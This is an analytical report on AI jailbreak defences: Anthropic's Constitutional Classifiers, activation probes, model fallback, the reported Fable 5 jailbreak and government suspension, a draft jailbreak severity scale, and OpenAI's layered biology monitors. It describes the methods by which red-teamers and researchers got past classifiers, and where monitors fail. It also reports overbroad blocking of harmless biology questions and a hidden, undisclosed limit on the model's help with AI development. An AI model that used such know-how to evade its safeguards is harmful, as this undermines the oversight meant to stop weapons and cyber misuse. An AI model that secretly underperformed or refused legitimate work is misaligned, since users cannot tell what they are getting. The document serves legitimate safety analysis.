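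People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so the paper doesn't show that the system with 0.38 points of extra refusals withstood that much human attack. The 86% figure doesn't describe jailbreaks in general, because the researchers had already removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers from an unguarded model. The low refusal rate depends on the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

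An average over all traffic conceals differences in how often users are refused. On a set of harmless chemistry questions from real users, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate on chemistry exam questions was 1.5% for those from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, but 26% for those from GPQA, a much harder and more specialised test. A working chemist was therefore far more likely than the average user to have a legitimate question blocked. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the small ones could not interpret the chemistry well enough.

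### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got all eight answers, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

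Anthropic reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort, but these figures include only people who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 people spent a total of more than 10,000 hours on the demonstration. The questions and the subject differed from those in the earlier test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, after invited testers had found none in two months, so the earlier result can't support a general claim that the method stops universal jailbreaks.

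Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment would be. An automatic grader told participants right away whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. This argument holds for amateurs, but a trained chemist can often judge an answer by reading it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger them and update them when it found a weakness. How much this helps depends on how quickly a company can notice a new jailbreak and how well it can repair the classifiers.

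### Repairing a filter from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had studied this kind of repair a few months earlier. They assume that no defence will stop every jailbreak, so a developer should be able to block a whole family of them after seeing only a few. In their method, the developer has a language model write many variations of an observed jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests, and then retrains the input filter on these variations together with harmless requests.

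The researchers tested the idea on six families of jailbreaks and three language models, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They retrained the filter on one successful example from each family and up to 1,000 generated variations per family. Retraining reduced the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, which imitated an attacker adapting to the repair, by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from the variations. The average success rate across both kinds of test was 12% when the filter was retrained on only the original examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% with the full set of variations.

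Peng and colleagues compared this with several other repairs, including text patterns that a language model wrote to match the attacks. The patterns worked well against the original jailbreaks but lost much more of their effect against altered ones. The retrained filter also refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

However, a developer can fix only the jailbreaks it notices, and the experiment assumed that it could recognise a successful one after the response had gone out. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and seldom uses it, the developer has little evidence of it. The approach is also better suited to harms that take many exchanges, as most weapons work presumably would, than to harms a single answer can cause.

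Since June 2026, Anthropic has also looked for misuse by giving Claude a short instruction, after each reply, to assess the safety of the conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The assessment includes a priority for human review. On one recent model, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate means about 100,000 mistakes in ten million harmless conversations, which would be high for blocking replies, but a mistaken flag for review doesn't take away the user's answer. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that it missed.

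### Reading the question and the answer together

Further red teaming of the 2025 design found two families of jailbreaks that exploited the same weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the input classifier received only the question and the output classifier only the answer. The jailbreaks made the harm hard to recognise in either one alone.

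These jailbreaks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that weakens the model less.

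The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then evaluates the response as Claude writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. An answer about "food flavourings" may look innocent on its own but suspicious next to the question that led to it. Human red-teamers found serious weaknesses at about half the previous rate. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because it used a larger model to check the output.

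### A cheap first stage

The second change was to use two classifiers in sequence. A small classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to stop the response. The system can tolerate many false positives from the first classifier because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage safeguards instead sorts requests by topic.

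In Anthropic's two-stage design, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-stage design uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total because it checks every exchange. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used even less compute.

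### Probes that read internal signals

It found one in a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal signals instead of its text. As Claude processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses for the next calculation and then discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

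pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ stands for the activations at token t, w for the learned weights and b for a constant. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

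A simple probe would raise too many false alarms, so the researchers made two adjustments in training. First, they averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't mark a whole response as harmful. Second, they changed how tokens are weighted. A harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences, but its label covers the whole text, so a standard training method would teach the probe to flag those openings too. Their method gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful, so it can learn that the opening is harmless and react only when the harmful part begins.

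On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate classifier caught more attacks together than either did alone, and they tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did. This fits Yang's finding that combining different mechanisms helps more than combining two language models.

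Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the redesign, adds that internal signals are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final text. This claim is plausible, but the stored exchanges are weak evidence for it because the people who wrote them were not trying to evade a probe.

In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, where a higher number means more likely harm:

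final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a biology student's question might get +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. After weighting, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a threshold of zero the student would still get an answer. A probe that scores harmless questions somewhat too high is therefore less of a problem than it would be if it decided alone.

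### Results of the redesign

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, starting with their own version of the 2025 system. They record a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Compute compared with the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
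|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic began using the newer system in early 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and Claude Fable 5 now runs behind filters of this kind.

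The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries against the final design, where about four would be expected if it were no better than the 2025 design. In that case, a gap that large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. The tests also used different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the work by Cunningham and colleagues in 2026, but the measurements are Anthropic's own.

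The final design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Anthropic calls the design's 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the original system, but that is relative to the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is a little under a third.

The final design went through an estimated 1,736 hours of human red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak "capable of answering all eight target questions at half the level of detail" of a model without safeguards. By that standard, an attack that answered seven of the eight questions would not count. The one high-risk vulnerability must have answered at least six. It might qualify under the definition the paper gives elsewhere, which requires a universal jailbreak to work consistently on a majority of the questions in a field.

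Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak that fully defeated the earlier two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The tests support the claim that the classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that none exist.

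### What a 0.05% refusal rate means

Suppose the final design handles ten million exchanges. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it refuses 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those were real attempts to get weapons information, the system wrongly refused 1,000 harmless exchanges. If only 50 were, it wrongly refused 4,950. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to review a sample of the refused exchanges to tell which case applies.

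Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, so 5,000 is the upper limit on mistaken refusals. The figure also doesn't measure false negatives, which would be among the 9,995,000 exchanges that the system let through.

The 2025 results on chemistry questions suggest that five thousand refusals in ten million would fall mostly on students and scientists, who have the most legitimate reasons to ask about the subjects the classifiers screen for. The same number of refusals would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over all users.

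## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak and a changed guardrail

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has classifiers that follow the final Constitutional Classifiers design but cover a much wider range of subjects. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these limits lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations that defend important software. The company had warned months earlier that a Mythos model could find and exploit vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) in critical software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

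Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions shows what abilities a user would gain by getting past all of Fable 5's guardrails. In one test, models had to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for part of the Firefox browser with some of its usual defences removed. Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model that Anthropic sold to the public, succeeded in 8.8%. UK AISI also had Mythos 5 attack a simulated company network that had no active defenders, and the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

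### Falling back to a weaker model

When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, and notifies the user. At launch, this process, called fallback, covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

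Fallback makes false positives less disruptive. A student whose harmless question about viruses triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model, and an attacker gets only the help that Opus 4.8 already offered. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag far more requests than it could have if each flag meant a refusal. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but if a company calls Fable 5 from its own software and hasn't set up a fallback, the request is blocked and the company gets a reason code.

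In its launch post, Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An outside tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 in June, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). Both figures can be right, since most sessions aren't about biology or chemistry, and Anthropic had chosen to send most questions on those subjects to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

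Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers on 410 attempts at a set of exploit-writing tasks, and they flagged 407, after an average of 27 turns. An agent may therefore do some early work on a task before the system recognises it. Anthropic also reports that in a separate set of cyber tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests, so the results show how the system handles open requests for an attack. Red teams test its resistance to jailbreaks.

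### Red teaming before the launch

Several groups tried to jailbreak the cyber safeguards before the launch. Many of them attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, as a stand-in for Fable 5.

| Tester | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions within a few hours; after about two more days, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
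| Public reward programme | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Two jailbreaks, each for one task, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private reward programme | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly the stand-in | One method that exploited a Firefox vulnerability, and some for simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of short tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |

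None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI had made progress towards one. When Anthropic released the model, UK AISI's testers were still modifying their attack and thought the new version might work on long tasks. UK AISI cautioned that the time it had spent did not measure the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The same caution applies to comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which UK AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours in April, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

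The reward programmes are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anthropic's launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but according to the system card, about 1,000 hours came from the public programme, in which people attacked the stand-in. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Anthropic's automated attacker could do both, and it completed some tasks, most of which Anthropic describes as simple.

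Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but had not claimed that they were unbreakable. It planned to detect and block any jailbreaks. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it uses the data only for safety.

### The limit that users were not told about

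Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. The launch version of the *System Card*, as quoted by a reader on the discussion site Hacker News, said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on such requests and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". By contrast, the limits on cybersecurity, biology and distillation all came with a notice.

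Anthropic said it set the limit out of concern that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. The limit also protected Anthropic's business, since its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Because the limit was hidden, engineers who received poor answers about training code and researchers trying to measure the model's ability could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had held it back.

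Criticism came quickly, and Fortune (2026) quotes one critic who wrote that concentrating these capabilities in a few companies slows scientific progress. Other reactions it collected were favourable. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote about how far the model outperformed others rather than about the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy also praised the release, but he had joined Anthropic the month before.

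On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card. Requests that trigger this limit now fall back to an Opus model, as with the other limits. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that the hidden version "was the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also warned that the change would increase false positives. A visible limit is easier to get around because each notice shows an attacker which wording failed, so the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests to stay effective.

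### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

People began claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have done so, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), however, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

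Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, made the finding that led to the model's suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

After learning of the report, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

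Anthropic complied but objected the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government cited its national security powers but did not explain the specific concern in its letter. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which Anthropic described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every company from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

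The circumstances gave the government some grounds for caution. The model had been public for three days, UK AISI had not finished its tests, and the unguarded version was unusually good at attacking software. If someone could extend the Amazon technique to harder tasks, Anthropic could repair the classifier but could not take back vulnerabilities the model had already revealed. Still, a short suspension while experts investigated would have been easier to defend than an order that gave no reasons or conditions for lifting it.

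Anthropic's main defence was that other models could produce what Fable 5 had produced in the report. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If these findings are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got from other models.

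The comparison covers only what the technique produced in the report, so it does not show what the technique could have produced on harder software, where Fable 5's underlying model is much stronger than the others. The technique still bypassed the guardrail, even if what it produced was minor. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, but it has not published the prompts or a test on difficult targets that would let an outsider check this.

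Anthropic's account also changed somewhat. On 12 June, within hours of the order, it said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code. This doesn't contradict the first account, but it makes the finding more serious than the request to read code and fix flaws that Anthropic first described.

### The safety margin

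Anthropic called the Amazon finding a minor jailbreak because, in its view, the technique had reached only the safety margin. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how the margin works, suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a request to write an exploit scores 0.9. With a blocking threshold of 0.8, an attacker can get an answer by disguising the request well enough to lower its score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, the classifier still blocks the disguised request, which scores 0.7. A request to check old code for common mistakes, which normally scores 0.5, would fall to 0.3 with the same disguise and get through. The tester could truthfully report a bypass, but Anthropic would have allowed this request if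 its classifier were more precise.

The drawback is that everyone who asks for the code check without disguising the request gets blocked. Some jailbreaks also lower the score much further than others, and some work on only one kind of request. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly stay within the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

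After the model returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers try to tell apart. Nearly every security skill can help both attackers and defenders, so the categories depend on which side an ability helps more.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
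| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
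| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates, studying past vulnerabilities | Allow; any block is a mistake or a cost of the margin |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the low-risk category, if Anthropic is right that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit is harder to place there, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its explanation of the margin does allow for minor jailbreaks that sometimes extend into ambiguous requests. But the argument that the exploit was harmless depends on how easily other models could write it, not on the kind of request it was.

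The line between the high-risk and low-risk categories is also unusual for a content guardrail because it depends on other companies' products. A vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk category, which is blocked, until a competitor releases a model that can find it too. The classifier has to estimate which category applies from the request and the code, often before anyone knows what the vulnerability is. Wide margins are one way to cope with that uncertainty.

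### The retrained classifier and the return

Anthropic considered the finding minor but, working with the government, trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

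Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The second claim matters because a 99% block rate doesn't by itself stop an attacker who keeps trying from getting past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a hundred blocked requests from one account would probably attract attention.

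The figure also applies only to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, a filter retrained on a known jailbreak was less effective against altered versions of it. Anthropic has not given a comparable figure for variations on the Amazon technique.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. The Decoder points out that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. Debugging is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so the company accepted more false positives among its ordinary customers to close a jailbreak that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new. This may have been a reasonable way to get the model back, but it makes little sense purely as a security measure.

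Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to independent confirmation, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion and omits CAISI's methods and results. Anthropic also says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon, but does not say whether the Amazon researchers agreed that their finding was minor. The block rate and the comparison with other models are also Anthropic's own results, and no independent party has published a check of either.

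### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the disagreement in June was about whether any bypass of a guardrail is a serious failure. Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no common way to answer this, and it began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors use the draft scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

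| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
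| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Without this rule, a well-known trick that works every time could get a high rating for producing information anyone can look up.

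The assessor may raise the resulting level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon, or one that becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A single output, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, can also justify raising the level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower level, though the developer can still influence the four scores that are added together.

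Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used Java logging library. It became public in December 2021 and allowed attackers to run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have counted as severe. If someone gets a model to find Log4Shell today, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, so the assessor stops there and records CJS-0.

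The rule would probably rate the Amazon report's finding CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. A finding that led the government to take a model away from all its users would then have been classed as for information only. This is a strong argument for having a scale, but also a reason to look closely at who measures the capability gain. Several of the models Anthropic used for comparison were its own. Each time a developer releases a stronger model, jailbreaks of the next one count as less serious on this scale, even if attackers' abilities have increased overall.

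The zero rule also favours developers when a tester demonstrates a jailbreak cautiously. A researcher who finds a way past the classifiers may try it only on an old, harmless vulnerability to avoid creating a new danger. If the assessor scores only that output, the technique is rated informational, even though the same prompt might work on something much harder. The assessor could raise the level but is not required to. Someone would have to test the technique on difficult targets in a controlled setting before it could be scored fairly.

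Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. It has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also started a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that designated government partners will get expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. This would let the government raise concerns before a release, when acting on them doesn't require taking a model away from its users.

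### Fewer biology fallbacks and more trusted access

Anthropic had expected its biology guardrail to frustrate users. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking the narrow set was enough, partly because a well-funded group could present dangerous work as ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse, so a request for help with that work could come from a drug company or a poisoner.

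On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

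The 85% figure, which comes from Anthropic's own testing, measures how much less often the classifier triggers, not whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate.

Anthropic loosened the cyber guardrail with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, every user may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June, the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to do much the same thing. Anthropic still aims to block the other risky dual-use requests that Fable 5 blocked. The change supports Anthropic's claim that most of the Amazon finding was low-risk, since the company now openly allows a similar use of a stronger model. It also means that at least part of the June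 bypass was a problem with where Anthropic had set the limit.

According to the card, Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, yet it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. A more accurate classifier could achieve both. Blocks in the margin may also not count as false positives, since the card's definition covers only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block" and Anthropic blocks requests in the margin on purpose. To a programmer with a harmless request, the two kinds of block would look the same.

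Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same as it does on the draft scale, this does not rule out jailbreaks at any level up to CJS-3.

Another way to reduce mistaken blocks is to check who is asking instead of guessing from the question. Anthropic calls this trusted access, and OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber capabilities in a similar way. Under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, approved organisations can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer limits on biology. Anthropic also planned a separate verification programme for access with fewer cyber limits. Businesses without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs for a person to review. The limit here is on what the product can do, so customers never get open-ended use of the model.

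Trusted access suits high-risk dual-use work, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and no classifier can tell them apart by wording. But someone has to verify the applicants, and an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company does. A stolen account is also more valuable when it has fewer limits.

Fallback has since spread to Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that flagged cyber requests to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's question is harmless. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching,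 the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback, because a weaker model's answer would be of no legitimate use to the person asking.

Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifiers stop. It says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies where its false positive rates are lowest. A biologist with a legitimate question may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

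Outside testing has not expanded along with access. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5. In June, UK AISI got further against Fable 5's safeguards within a few days than participants in the reward programmes had. The tester that came closest to breaking the old guardrails has therefore not checked Anthropic's claims about the newer ones.

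## OpenAI's layered safeguards from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has built up its guardrails in layers, first against biological weapons and later against cyberattacks. *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a July 2025 model that could search the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself, describes an early version. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, meaning it might help a novice create a known biological threat. The company had no definitive evidence of this, but its previous models had come close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model up to it.

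Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that making a weapon takes many steps and expected an attacker to question the model for weeks or months. That gives the company time to notice the account, so no single layer has to stop every question.

### Two monitors for biology

As the first layer, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. Two monitors then checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final replies. A fast classifier flagged text about biology. For flagged text, a slower reasoning model compared the reply with a written list of biological threats and determined whether the user could see it. The slower check therefore needed to run on only part of the traffic, as in Anthropic's two-stage design.

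OpenAI reports each monitor's recall, the share of relevant material it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged material that is relevant. The biology classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on a sample resembling real traffic. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on deliberately hard examples. OpenAI had favoured recall over precision, and about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in that test was harmless.

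These figures allow a rough estimate of the layers' combined effect. On prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model alone responded safely 87.9% of the time, so 1,000 such prompts would produce about 121 unsafe answers. If the classifier sends 96% of those to the monitor and the monitor catches 83.8% of what it receives, they stop about 97 and let 24 through, or 2.4% of the original thousand. The estimate combines three different tests and assumes that the layers' errors are independent, which is generous because a question disguised well enough to get an unsafe answer from the model may also get past the monitor.

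Outside red teams, including UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, found ways past the safeguards. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities they found, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices. One change appears in the test of the reasoning monitor, which included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. AI Lab Watch objects that it is unclear how hard the next vulnerability is to find after these repairs. The objection is fair, and it would help to know how long a new team needed to break the repaired system.

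OpenAI also prepared for jailbreaks found after launch. It invited selected researchers to try to complete a "ladder" of several forbidden steps using one jailbreak strategy, and paid for successful reports. A separate team was to reproduce each reported jailbreak, repair the monitors and decide whether the model needed retraining.

### The first model with a "Critical" cyber rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the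 model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

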